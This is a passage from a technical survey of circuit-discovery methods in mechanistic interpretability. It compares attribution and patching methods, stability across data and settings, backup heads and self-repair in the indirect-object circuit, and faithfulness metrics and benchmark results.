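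$$\text{EAP-IG: } (a^K - a^0) \, \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g^k \qquad \text{CEAP: } \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g^k \, (a^{k+1} - a^k)$$

where $K$ is the number of steps, $a^k$ is the activation after $k$ steps and $g^k$ is the slope at that point.

The two agree when the activation changes by the same amount at every step. Otherwise, EAP-IG can put edges in the wrong order. The example below has four steps, the slope is constant within each step, and the output is the sum of the two edges' separate contributions.

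| | Change in activation | Slope | True effect | EAP-IG | CEAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge 1 | 7, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 7 | 2.5 | 7 |
| Edge 2 | 2.5 at each step | 0.5 at each step | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Most of the change in edge 1 happens in a step where the output still responds to it. EAP-IG weights that step the same as the three steps where the output doesn't respond, so it ranks edge 1 below edge 2.

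Wu and colleagues prove that when the output is a sum of separate branches like these, conductance always gives the right order but EAP-IG doesn't always do so. Edges in real networks often interact, so the result doesn't always apply to them.

The stability test compared circuits found using four subsets of 1,000 inputs, drawn from datasets of about 10,000. It covered two sizes of GPT-2 and two of Pythia, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI. Across subsets, CEAP's circuits overlapped about as much as EAP-IG's or more, and they reproduced the model's behavior about as well. Both methods used 200 steps, so the greater overlap didn't come from extra computation.

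However, the theorem doesn't explain why CEAP was more stable. It concerns whether the scores are in the right order, and a method that made the same mistake on every subset would be perfectly stable. CEAP's main advantage may be that it removes some of the error that resampling can't reveal.

### Changes in settings

Méloux and colleagues also kept the data fixed and varied the settings, using seven combinations of scoring method, replacement value and rule for combining an edge's scores. They compared each resulting circuit with the median circuit of the set. In the instruction-trained Llama model, the lowest overlap was 0.086 on the year-range task and 0.071 on IOI.

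These two numbers mean different things. The table shows both, along with the lowest overlap for IOI in the base model. The highest possible overlap is what the index would be if the smaller circuit lay entirely inside the larger one.

| Comparison | Edges in each circuit | Shared edges | Overlap | Highest possible | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Instruct, year range | 10 and 28 | 3 | 0.086 | 0.36 | About 0.2 |
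| Llama-Instruct, IOI | 9 and 6 | 1 | 0.071 | 0.67 | About 0.7 |
| Llama, IOI | 448 and 7 | 7 | 0.016 | 0.016 | About 0.6 |

The year-range result is the most worrying because both circuits match the model on about 80% of inputs but share only three edges. The IOI circuits in the second row are both so inaccurate that their disagreement matters little. In the last row, the larger circuit contains every edge of the smaller one, so the low index reflects only the difference in size.

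Some of this variation arises because different replacement values measure different things, not because of error. The rule for combining scores also changes what is measured. If an edge has nine scores of 0 and one of 10, their sum is 10 but their median is 0.

### Different mechanisms for different inputs

If a network handles some inputs differently from others, a perfect method should return different circuits for them. Wu and colleagues tested for this by finding a separate circuit for each of 1,000 inputs from several sentence templates. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups, with substantial overlap within each group and almost no shared edges between them. For IOI and in Pythia-160M, they also found that circuits depended on the template.

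The agreement templates are not all paraphrases of one another, which may explain some of the split. After "The books from the shelves", the verb has to agree with "books", so the model must carry the noun's number forward from an earlier word. After "The books that the child", the verb has to agree with the last word, "child", so the noun's number doesn't need to move between tokens. It would therefore be surprising if the two circuits were the same.

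Wu and colleagues cite the earlier variance study by Méloux and colleagues as evidence that rewording changes circuits dramatically. But that study found a mean overlap of 0.799 under rewording, the highest of its three tests, which doesn't fit that claim well. The two studies probably seem to disagree because they compared different things. Méloux and colleagues compared circuits averaged over whole datasets, and averaging can hide differences between templates. Their rewording test also left out subject–verb agreement, the task with the clearest split.

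In one case, Wu and colleagues found a circuit that promoted plural verbs on one sentence, but patching it on another sentence promoted singular verbs. They conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find, because people can phrase a task in an unlimited number of ways. This conclusion goes further than the evidence, because many templates could share a few circuits. The agreement templates in GPT-2 small fell into only two main groups.

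Training a network with mostly zero weights doesn't seem to solve the problem. In OpenAI's sparse models, circuits for different templates overlapped more as sparsity increased, but so did circuits for different tasks. The network may simply be reusing the few connections it has.

Some apparent differences between inputs come from how faithfulness is calculated. It is usually the circuit's change in output divided by the full model's, so a perfect score is 1. Suppose the model's output changes by 0.05 between the corrupt and clean inputs and the circuit's changes by 0.15. The ratio is 3, far from 1, even though the gap is only 0.10. On another input, the model's output might change by 4.0 and the circuit's by 3.0. That ratio is 0.75, much closer to 1, but the gap is ten times as large. Wu and colleagues found that extreme scores on single inputs usually occurred because the full model's output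 had barely changed.

### When a dataset mixes mechanisms

A circuit that is faithful to a whole dataset may describe more than one mechanism. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, showed this by combining two tasks, addition and entity binding. In the entity binding task, a model reads "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C" and then says what box D contains. They used EAP-IG on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and kept the top 5% of edges.

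| Data used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit from the mixed data does well on both tasks, although neither single-task circuit works on the other task. It is mostly a union of the single-task circuits. Of its edges, 28% appear in both, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither.

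Rai and colleagues then looked for the same problem within single tasks. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, such as IOI with three people instead of two, and tested whether a circuit found on one variant worked on another. Across three models and 136 pairs of variants, both circuits worked on the other variant in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in seven.

The seven pairs are good evidence of different mechanisms, but the 86 are harder to interpret because one mechanism in a pair may include the other, or the circuits may differ because of sampling. The researchers allowed for chance variation in the test inputs, but not for the variation that would come from finding each circuit again on new data. Entity binding accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mainly describe one task.

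Edge overlap was a poor predictor of whether circuits would transfer. The median Jaccard index was 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both directions, 0.55 for pairs that transferred in only one, and 0.45 for pairs that transferred in neither. Two circuits with an index of about 0.55 may or may not be interchangeable, which is another reason to interpret the bootstrap average of 0.561 cautiously.

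Their remedy is to score every edge on each input, group inputs with similar scores, and find a circuit for each group. On a mixture of IOI and repeated sequences in GPT-2 small, this method formed seven groups, each containing inputs from only one task. It also separated the two variants in all seven pairs where neither circuit had transferred, and in four of these the resulting circuits clearly specialised in different variants. For the other pairs, the groups weren't consistently more informative than random ones.

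The method needs edge scores for single inputs, which are much noisier than averages. It also needs a set number of groups. The automatic rule for choosing that number split single tasks into too many groups, so the researchers used the number of variants they had written. Someone studying an unfamiliar behavior wouldn't know that number.

### Averaging over paraphrases

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, take nearly the opposite approach and treat differences between paraphrases as noise. Their method, Spectral Circuit Analysis, ranks attention heads and MLP weight matrices without using corrupt inputs:

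1. Take 100 sentences for a task and write five paraphrases of each.
2. Calculate how a small change in each weight would affect the model's loss on the task, and average these gradients over the five paraphrases.
3. For the attention heads in each layer, and separately for the MLP matrices, find the few directions that account for 95% of the total squared size of the gradients.
4. Score each head or matrix by multiplying two numbers, one for how well the gradients in its group agree in direction and one for how much of the main directions lies in its own weights.

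If the differences between paraphrases are independent noise, averaging over five paraphrases reduces that noise by a little more than half. On twelve tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, Zhang and colleagues report rankings comparable to or better than those of EAP and EAP-IG. For IOI, their ten highest-ranked heads were all among the 26 in the published circuit, but so were the top ten from EAP-IG.

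These comparisons measure how good the ranking is, so they don't establish that the method is more stable when the sentences change. The method also ranks 168 large units instead of about 32,000 edges, which alone could make its results look steadier without making them more informative about connections.

The differences between paraphrases may not all be noise. In the IOI data, the gradients for two paraphrases of one sentence differed 57% as much as the averaged gradients for two different sentences. On a task about the colours of objects, the figure was 81%. If the network uses different mechanisms for different wordings, averaging over paraphrases removes some of what a researcher would want to find.

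### What more data can fix

Using more inputs reduces sampling error, but slowly. With a coefficient of variation of 1, a researcher would need about 3,200 inputs to distinguish two edges whose average effects differ by 5% (a gap of two standard errors). With exact patching, where the coefficient is 0.5, 800 inputs would be enough. Patching every edge of GPT-2 small on 800 inputs would take tens of millions of runs, but only the edges near the cut-off need such precision. Patching 100 of those would take about 0.3% as many runs. It would also remove the gradient error for the edges tested, although an edge that EAP-IG had badly underestimated might not be selected for testing.

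More data won't make results from different settings agree, because an edge can truly have a large average effect and a small median effect. Researchers can only choose the settings that fit their question, report them, and check which edges still appear under other reasonable settings.

When a network uses different mechanisms on different inputs, more data can be misleading. Suppose an edge has an effect of 2 on half of the inputs and no effect on the rest. Its average effect and coefficient of variation are both 1. As the dataset grows, the estimate converges to 1, an effect that the edge doesn't have on any input. Splitting the inputs into the right two groups would reveal the true effects, but each group would have only half the data.

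## Why the three kinds of evidence disagree

Recorded activations, weights and interventions can point to different components of the same network even when every measurement is exact. More data would not remove such a disagreement, because the sources often measure different things.

An estimand is the exact quantity that a measurement is meant to estimate. If two sources have the same estimand and give different numbers, at least one of them is wrong, and the researchers have a dispute about facts. If the estimands differ, both numbers can be right. Suppose source A reports $\hat{a}$, which is its estimand $\theta_A$ plus an error $e_A$, and source B reports $\hat{b}$ in the same way. Then

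$$\hat{a} - \hat{b} = (\theta_A - \theta_B) + (e_A - e_B)$$

Better methods and more inputs shrink the second bracket but leave the first alone.

EAP and exact patching both estimate the effect of patching an edge, so when they disagree, EAP is wrong. Noising and denoising measure different effects. The IOI head that scored 0.294 under noising and 2.575 under denoising has both effects, so no further experiment will show that one score is right and the other wrong. Researchers can also disagree about how to interpret measurements, as two teams did over small networks trained on group multiplication.

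### Two units that do the same job

A very small network shows how far correct measurements can diverge. Its input $x$ is either 0 or 1, two units copy it, so that $h_1 = h_2 = x$, and the output is

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - 1)$$

The output $y$ equals the sum of the two units, up to a maximum of 1. When $x$ is 1, the sum is 2, so $y$ is 1. Setting $h_1$ to 0 lowers the sum to 1, and $y$ is still 1. Setting both units to 0 lowers $y$ to 0.

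| Measurement | Result for each unit | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with $y$ over inputs | 1 | Whether the unit's value varies with the output |
| Weight into each ReLU | 1 | How strongly the output formula counts the unit |
| Ablating the unit at $x = 1$ | 0 | What $y$ loses if only this unit is missing |
| Gradient at $x = 1$ | 0 | How $y$ responds to a tiny change in the unit |
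| Gradient averaged from $x = 0$ to $x = 1$, times the unit's change | 0.5 | The unit's share of the whole rise in $y$ |
| Restoring the unit at $x = 0$ | 1 | What the unit can produce without the other |

The gradient is 0 because both ReLUs are rising at a sum of 2 and their slopes cancel. Along the path from $x = 0$, the slope is 1 until the sum reaches 1, then 0, so the average slope is 0.5.

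Every entry is correct. The output needs at least one of the two units, and either is enough. Someone would leave both units out of the circuit if they had only the ablation result, and would include both if they had only the correlations.

A gradient can also be the correct slope and still be a wrong estimate of the effect of ablation. The two gradients add up to 0, so a researcher who used them to predict the effect of ablating both units would expect no change, but the true change is 1.

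*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes redundancy of this sort as an OR gate and contrasts it with two other gates. An AND gate needs both inputs, and an ADDER gate sums their separate effects. With the same two units, the effects at $x = 1$ (or, for restoring, at $x = 0$) are:

| Gate | Output | Corrupt one unit | Restore one unit | Corrupt both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
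| OR | The formula above | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| AND | $\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - 1)$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ADDER | $h_1 + h_2$ | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Noising finds both inputs of an AND gate but misses both inputs of an OR gate, and denoising does the reverse. Either method finds every input of an ADDER gate. A circuit with one branch of an OR gate already has the gate's full effect, so a search that selects only for faithfulness can leave out the other branch. Using noising and denoising together recovers both branches.

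Real attention heads are hard to classify as logic gates. Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined 36 pairs of IOI heads in which one head depends on a signal from the other. In every pair, each head mattered less once the other was ablated. An AND gate gives this result, but so does a simple chain, because cutting a second link has little effect once the first is cut. Transformers compiled from human-written programs are common test cases, but in 99 of 129 of them, noising and denoising gave the same score for every component and input pair. A method can therefore do well on those 99 networks without being tested on redundancy.

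Redundancy can also make a search return different circuits that do the same thing. Bayat Makou and colleagues ran ACDC on a copying task in five Pythia models, using tokens from four frequency bands in the training data and a control sample. Three runs per condition in each model gave 75 circuits. Circuits from different bands contained different edges, but edges found in only one band usually helped on the others too. In every model above 70 million parameters, a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers suggest that greedy pruning keeps some redundant routes and removes others, and that small differences in the inputs determine which ones remain. Their tests detected a real difference in small transformers trained to follow two separate rules, so the result doesn't seem to come from insensitive tests.

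### The indirect-object circuit

The IOI study is the standard example of researchers using all three kinds of evidence on one behaviour. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, using interventions to find the attention heads that mattered and the other two kinds of evidence to work out what those heads did.

The first experiment patched the direct path from each head to the logits, using activations from sentences with three unrelated names. Patching any of three late heads sharply lowered the logit difference. The recorded attention patterns showed that these heads got their information mostly from "Mary", which received an average of 59% of their attention from the final token. The more attention a head gave a name, the more its output raised that name's logit, with a correlation above 0.81.

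Wang and colleagues used the weights to test whether the three heads copy the names they attend to. They took the residual stream at each name after the first MLP block, multiplied it by a head's OV matrix, and converted the result into logits. This simulates a head that attends only to that name. For all three heads, the name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The researchers called them name mover heads. The test doesn't rely on weights alone, because it starts from recorded activations.

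Patching two other heads raised the logit difference. These heads attend to names, as name movers do, but write the opposite. With the sign of the OV matrix reversed, they passed the copying test 98% of the time, compared with 12% for an average head. Wang and colleagues speculate that these negative name movers may keep the model from being overconfident.

Wang and colleagues next asked why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not "John". Attention depends on the query, so they patched the paths from earlier heads into the name movers' queries. Patching four of these heads, which attend mostly to the second "John", made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". These S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) send two signals, one for the repeated name and one for the position where it first occurred, and the position signal had the larger effect.

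Tracing the S-inhibition heads' values back one more step led to heads that detect the repetition. Duplicate token heads attend from the second "John" to the first. Induction heads attend from the second "John" to the word after the first one, where previous token heads have recorded that "John" came before. In the complete account, early heads detect the repeated name, the S-inhibition heads steer attention away from it, and the name movers copy the remaining name.

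The three kinds of evidence fit together here because each gave different information about the circuit. Patching identified heads and connections that affected the answer, attention patterns showed which tokens a head took information from, and the OV matrix showed what the head did with that information. The evidence is less complete for the early part of the account, which rests mainly on patching and attention patterns because Wang and colleagues did not have time to check the weights of the duplicate token and induction heads as thoroughly as they wanted.

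### Backup heads and self-repair

When Wang and colleagues ablated three heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, even though removing them should ruin the model's performance if they copy the answer to the output. They repeated the path patching in the damaged model and found other heads writing the answer. They selected the eight with the most influence and called them backup name movers. Four behaved much like the original three heads, two copied both names equally, and two mostly copied the repeated name.

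The ablation result and the earlier patching result don't necessarily contradict each other, because the two experiments measure different quantities. Patching the direct path to the logits measures a head's direct effect, while ablating the head measures its total effect, which includes the effect of any resulting changes in later heads.

This is not quite the redundancy of the two-unit network. Ablating $h_1$ there does nothing to $h_2$, and the output survives because it had more input than it needed. The backup heads change their own outputs. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, describe this with another small model:

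$$y = x + f \qquad f = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x = u \\ u & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $u$ is the input, $x$ normally equals $u$, and $f$ is a backup. With $u = 1$, the output is 1 + 0. If a researcher sets $x$ to 0, the backup switches on and the output is 0 + 1. The total effect is zero, but with $f$ held at its original value the direct effect would be −1.

McGrath and colleagues looked for this behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. For each layer, they compared the layer's direct effect on the top token's logit with the drop in that logit when they ablated the layer. The drop should be at least as large as the direct effect, since ablation can also disrupt later layers. For most layers and prompts, it was smaller. In one example, ablating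 the attention heads of layer 18 made those of layer 20 contribute more. They called this compensation the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off.

Late MLP blocks also compensated. They normally lower the logit of the most likely token, and they lowered it less when attention layers stopped promoting that token. At middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Wang and colleagues had suspected that backups come from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. The Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, so self-repair doesn't require it, although it could still have contributed in GPT-2.

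Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, moved from whole layers to single heads, and from factual prompts to ordinary text. They define self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the ablated head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found it in several model families and sizes. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, and for some tokens the model did better without the head.

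Some of this repair involves no backup at all. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a factor that grows with the stream's size. Ablating a head usually shrinks the stream, so the model divides by less and every remaining contribution grows. Suppose the correct token's logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5, and ablation makes everything 2% larger. The logit changes by

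$$0.02 \times 10 - 1.02 \times 0.5 = -0.31$$

instead of −0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they regard the figure as a rough indication.

Another part of the disagreement comes from neurons that normally cancel some of what a head writes. If the head adds 1.0 to a logit and the neurons respond by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the cancellation, so the logit falls by only 0.3. A small ablation effect is therefore weak evidence of a backup mechanism.

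Still, some heads seem ready to take over. When Rushing and Nanda gave the backup name movers the residual stream that the original name movers receive, the backups began to move names. Some backups also move names in ordinary text when nothing is ablated. One explanation is that many heads can do the same job, and each does it only if the residual stream shows that no earlier head has. Rushing and Nanda call this speculative, and note that induction heads don't seem to be repaired in the same way.

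They also argue that self-repair harms circuit discovery less than one might expect. A few components matter far more than the rest, so an important head should still stand out when repair hides part of its effect. This is reasonable for the average head, but not for the IOI name movers, because repair hid nearly all of their effect.

### Ablating components together

Recent methods look for backups by ablating components in combination. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, start from a set of heads already known to matter:

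1. Ablate each other head alone and measure how much the model's predictions change.
2. Ablate the known set.
3. With the set still ablated, ablate each other head as well and measure the further change.
4. Rank the heads by how much their effect grew between steps 1 and 3.

In the two-unit network, if $h_1$ is the known set, the effect of $h_2$ grows from 0 to 1. If we add a third unit, $h_3 = x$, that connects to nothing, its effect stays at 0. In the intact network at $x = 1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$ have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect, so no score based only on these can distinguish a backup from a useless unit. Gong and colleagues prove that such cases exist in general. The averaged gradient does distinguish the two units, with 0.5 for $h_2$ and 0 for $h_3$, because it also uses states between the two inputs.

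In the test on GPT-2 small, the known set was the three name movers, and the method had to find the eight documented backups among the other 141 heads. The score below is the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| Ranking by | Score |
|---|---|
| EAP-IG, intact model | 0.581 |
| Single ablation, intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient method, intact model | 0.665 |
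| Effect after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
| Growth in effect | 0.941 |

Averaging gradients helped much less here than in the two-unit network. The result also depends on removing the right heads. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those whose removal did similar damage, and the 16 closest matches gave an average score of only 0.40.

The comparison favours methods that remove the name movers, because Wang and colleagues identified the backups that way. Gong and colleagues ran a more independent test of whether the selected heads carry out the repair. With the name movers ablated, they froze the top eight heads at their original outputs, which stopped them from compensating. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 when they froze the documented backups and 0.27, with wide variation, when they froze random heads. The method therefore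 finds heads that matter for the repair, including some outside the published list.

The evidence beyond this circuit is weaker. Growth in effect correlated positively with measured repair in 11 of 12 further tests across four types of mechanism, but the average correlation over the 12 tests was only 0.12. The method also needs a researcher to supply the known set.

The documented backups may not all be backups either. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured how each one's noising effect changed when the name movers were ablated. The effect hardly changed for three of the four that most resemble name movers. It rose from 0.05 to 0.31 for one of the others, and from −0.36 to 0.24 for another, which switched from hurting the right answer to helping it. Gong and colleagues found that the group as a whole does compensate, with its direct contribution rising from 0.57 to 1.68. But a few heads may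 account for most of that rise, while others do much the same thing whether or not the name movers are present.

*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) takes a different approach, based on a philosophical puzzle about causes. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle anyway, so comparing the outcomes with and without her throw shows no difference. Holding fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit resolves the puzzle, because the bottle would then have survived without Suzy's throw. The equivalent in a network is to patch a component while holding chosen later components, called witnesses, at their original values.

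Ordinary noising gave the backup name movers, scored as a group, an effect of 0.74 and the original name movers only 0.14. Holding witnesses fixed reversed the order, with 0.60 for the backups and 1.16 for the originals. Both rankings are correct, because the ordinary scores measure what the model loses when the remaining heads can respond, while the scores with witnesses held fixed come closer to what each group contributes in normal operation.

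Holding witnesses fixed reveals a hidden effect only when the components that hide it react to the intervention. In the model with the backup $f$, keeping $f$ at 0 reveals the full effect of $x$. In the two-unit network, keeping $h_2$ at 1 leaves the output at 1, and only ablating both units reveals the redundancy. The search method JuntaLearner therefore learns which sets of heads to patch together, starting with large sets and moving to smaller ones. It can also hold witnesses fixed.

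They compared it with exact patching of single heads on five tasks in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each score is an average over circuit sizes, with extra weight on small circuits.

| Measure | JuntaLearner, one setting per model | Exact patching of single heads |
|---|---|---|
| Performance lost when the circuit is patched | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Faithfulness | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Loss on the task minus damage to other tasks | 0.48 | 0.47 |

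The negligible gain suggests that interactions matter less for a typical ranking of heads than the name movers imply. Choosing the best setting for each task and measure raised the scores to 0.67, 0.61 and 0.54, but the researchers used those same scores to make the choice. Holding all eligible witnesses fixed made all three scores worse on GPT-2 and Llama. The clearest advantage was speed on the largest model, where training took 14–16 minutes on the slowest task, compared with 97 minutes for exact patching.

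### Information that the network does not use

Probes and ablations can also disagree. In the two-unit network with the extra unit $h_3$, a probe on $h_3$ could predict whether $x$ is 0 or 1 with perfect accuracy, yet no change to $h_3$ would affect the output. They disagree because the probe tests whether the information is present, while the ablation tests whether the output depends on it. A large virtual weight can also suggest a connection that the network doesn't use, because the two features it joins may never be active together.

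Information can also be present at one layer and gone by the output. McGrath and colleagues give the example of one component that writes $x$ and a later one that writes $f = -x$, so that the output $x + f$ is always 0. A probe placed between the two components would recover $x$ perfectly, because $x$ is present at that point.

The IOI circuit contains a more realistic case. Wang and colleagues patched the outputs of the duplicate token and induction heads with outputs from other sentences. When the new sentence changed the position signal, the drop in logit difference was at least 88% of the drop from patching the S-inhibition heads. When it changed the repeated name but kept the position, the drop was below 8% of that baseline. So even if a probe could identify the name from those heads' outputs, the model's choice between Mary and John would hardly depend on that information.

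The opposite mistake is to conclude that the network doesn't use a component because ablating it has no effect. Ablating $h_1$ alone has no more effect than ablating $h_3$, but the output depends on $h_1$ once $h_2$ is ablated. Even a joint ablation tests only the behaviour being measured. Information that doesn't affect which name the model picks could still affect the rest of the sentence.

### Patching a single direction

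The last conflict concerns interventions that replace only one direction in a component's activation. Researchers use these to test whether the direction carries a particular piece of information. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argued in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* that such a test can succeed on a direction the network doesn't normally use, because replacing it can activate a dormant pathway.

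Suppose a component's activation has two numbers, $(a, b)$. The first always equals the input $x$, but nothing later in the network depends on it. The second affects the output but is 0 on every natural input. The activation is therefore $(0, 0)$ when $x = 0$ and $(1, 0)$ when $x = 1$. Now run the network with $x = 0$ and patch the diagonal direction $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ with its value from the other input:

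$$(0, 0) + \big[(1, 0) \cdot v\big]\, v = (0.5,\ 0.5)$$

The second number is now 0.5, so the output changes. Replacing the whole activation would have given $(1, 0)$ and left the output unchanged. The patch mixed the first number, which varies with $x$ but doesn't affect the output, with the second, which affects the output but is the same for every $x$. A method such as DAS could select this diagonal.

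Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom had developed DAS, disagreed. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, they argued that the definition of an illusion is too broad because it also covers some intuitive and desirable explanations. They attributed the examples found in real models to how Makelov, Lange and Nanda had trained and evaluated the directions.

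Part of this dispute is about what to measure. Patching the diagonal shows that the direction can control the output, but not that the network uses it to carry $x$. But whether a particular published direction depends on a dormant pathway is a factual question that recordings can help answer. In the example, recordings would show that $b$ is 0 on every input, so $b$ can't be how the network transmits $x$. Real activations are seldom that constant, so a researcher has to decide how much natural variation along a direction is enough to count it as used.

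## How a proposed circuit is tested

A proposed circuit may fail to reproduce the behaviour, leave out components the network relies on, or include components that contribute nothing. Wang and colleagues checked the IOI circuit for each error separately, using criteria they called faithfulness, completeness and minimality.

To test faithfulness, a researcher ablates everything outside the circuit and checks whether the circuit still does the task about as well as the full network. The two-unit network from the previous section shows why this test isn't enough. Its output is 1 as long as either $h_1$ or $h_2$ copies an input of 1, so a circuit containing only $h_1$ is faithful but incomplete. If the researcher also ablates $h_1$ in both the circuit and the full network, the circuit's output falls to 0 while the network's stays at 1, which shows that the circuit is missing something.

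| Proposed circuit | Faithful | Complete | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | Yes | No | Yes |
| $h_1$ and $h_2$ | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$ | Yes | Yes | No |

Testing minimality also requires removing components in combination, because removing one unit at a time would make both $h_1$ and $h_2$ appear superfluous when they are not. The 26 heads of the IOI circuit have about 67 million subsets, too many to check in practice. Wang and colleagues' circuit did much better than a simpler circuit that met only the faithfulness criterion, but it failed the hardest tests.

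### Faithfulness as a number

Researchers often put faithfulness on a scale where 0 means no better than an empty circuit and 1 means the same as the full network:

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(N) - m(\emptyset)}$$

where $m$ is the output measure, $C$ is the circuit, $N$ is the full network and $\emptyset$ is the network with every component ablated. If the logit difference is 3.0 for the full network, −1.0 for the empty circuit and 2.6 for the circuit, faithfulness is 3.6/4.0, or 0.9.

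A circuit can score above 1 by leaving out components that push the network away from the right answer, such as the negative name movers in the IOI circuit. If omitting them raised the circuit's logit difference to 3.8, faithfulness would be 4.8/4.0, or 1.2. The circuit would then do the task better than the full network does, so it would describe the network less accurately than the circuit that scored 0.9.

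### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB: A Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) measures these two goals separately. Its tasks are IOI, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions in an easy and a harder set. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. Every input has a fixed corrupt counterpart. The final scores come from a private test set, whose IOI examples use names and objects that don't appear in the public data.

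The benchmark tests a method's circuits at several sizes, from 0.1% of the network's edges upwards. If $C_k$ is the circuit containing a share $k$ of the edges, the two measures are

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\, dk \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\, dk$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) measures how well circuits do the task, so higher is better. The circuit–model distance (CMD) is 0 when circuits match the full model and grows as they diverge from it. If faithfulness is 0.5 for every circuit with up to half of the edges and 1.5 for every larger one, the CPR is 1.0, which looks like a perfect match, but the CMD is 0.5.

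EAP-IG did best overall, and exact patching of single edges sometimes did much worse. On IOI, exact patching had a CMD of 0.02 in GPT-2 small but 0.49 in Qwen-2.5, where EAP-IG had a CMD of 0.02. Mueller and colleagues suggest that exact patching did worse because it was too slow to run on as many examples.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of eight new methods from three teams. The best entries combined scores from several methods or filtered out edges whose effects changed sign between resamples of the data.

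| Task and model | CMD: EAP-IG | CMD: best entry | CPR: EAP-IG | CPR: best entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.03 | 0.02 | 1.85 | 2.43 |
| IOI, Gemma-2 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 3.20 | 3.01 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 1.16 | 1.19 |
| Multiple choice, Llama-3.1 | 0.14 | 0.45 | 1.05 | 1.22 |
| Easy science, Gemma-2 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 1.53 | 1.63 |

No team entered a result for the harder science questions in Llama, where plain EAP still has the best CMD, at 0.18.

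The CPR of 1.85 and the CMD of 0.03 must come from different sets of circuits, because circuits with an average faithfulness of 1.85 have a CMD of at least 0.85. Presumably the first set keeps only edges that help the answer, while the second keeps any edge with a large effect. A method that leads on both measures therefore hasn't necessarily found a single circuit that does well on both.

A low CMD is also weak evidence about the quality of circuits small enough to read. The measure weights all circuit sizes evenly, so circuits with under 1% of the edges account for only a hundredth of the range of sizes. A method whose circuits recovered none of the model's performance at up to 1% of the edges, and all of it from 2% upwards, would have a CMD of about 0.015, as good as the leading IOI scores. In GPT-2 small, 1% of the edges is already about 320.

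### How ablation changes the score

The benchmark fixes its corrupt inputs because earlier scores depended heavily on such choices. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) compared the methods of seven circuit studies and found that no two were the same. They then re-tested the IOI circuit. In the original test, Wang and colleagues replaced the heads outside this circuit with average values, and the circuit recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference.

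Ablating edges instead of whole heads raised the score, to a median well above 100% at the token positions specified in the circuit. Ablating at every token position lowered it. Using values from another input instead of averages also lowered it, though the difference was statistically clear only for heads. Some scores across the variations were below 0%. The result above 100% is the most troubling because it comes from the most direct test of the IOI circuit, which is a claim about edges at particular tokens.

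Even the order of the arithmetic affected the score. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging the differences first gives 2.5 for both, a score of 100%. Calculating each prompt's percentage first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. On the real data, the second procedure gave substantially higher scores. Scores for single prompts varied widely, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent. A circuit can therefore average near 100% even if its logit differences are too small on some prompts and too large on others.

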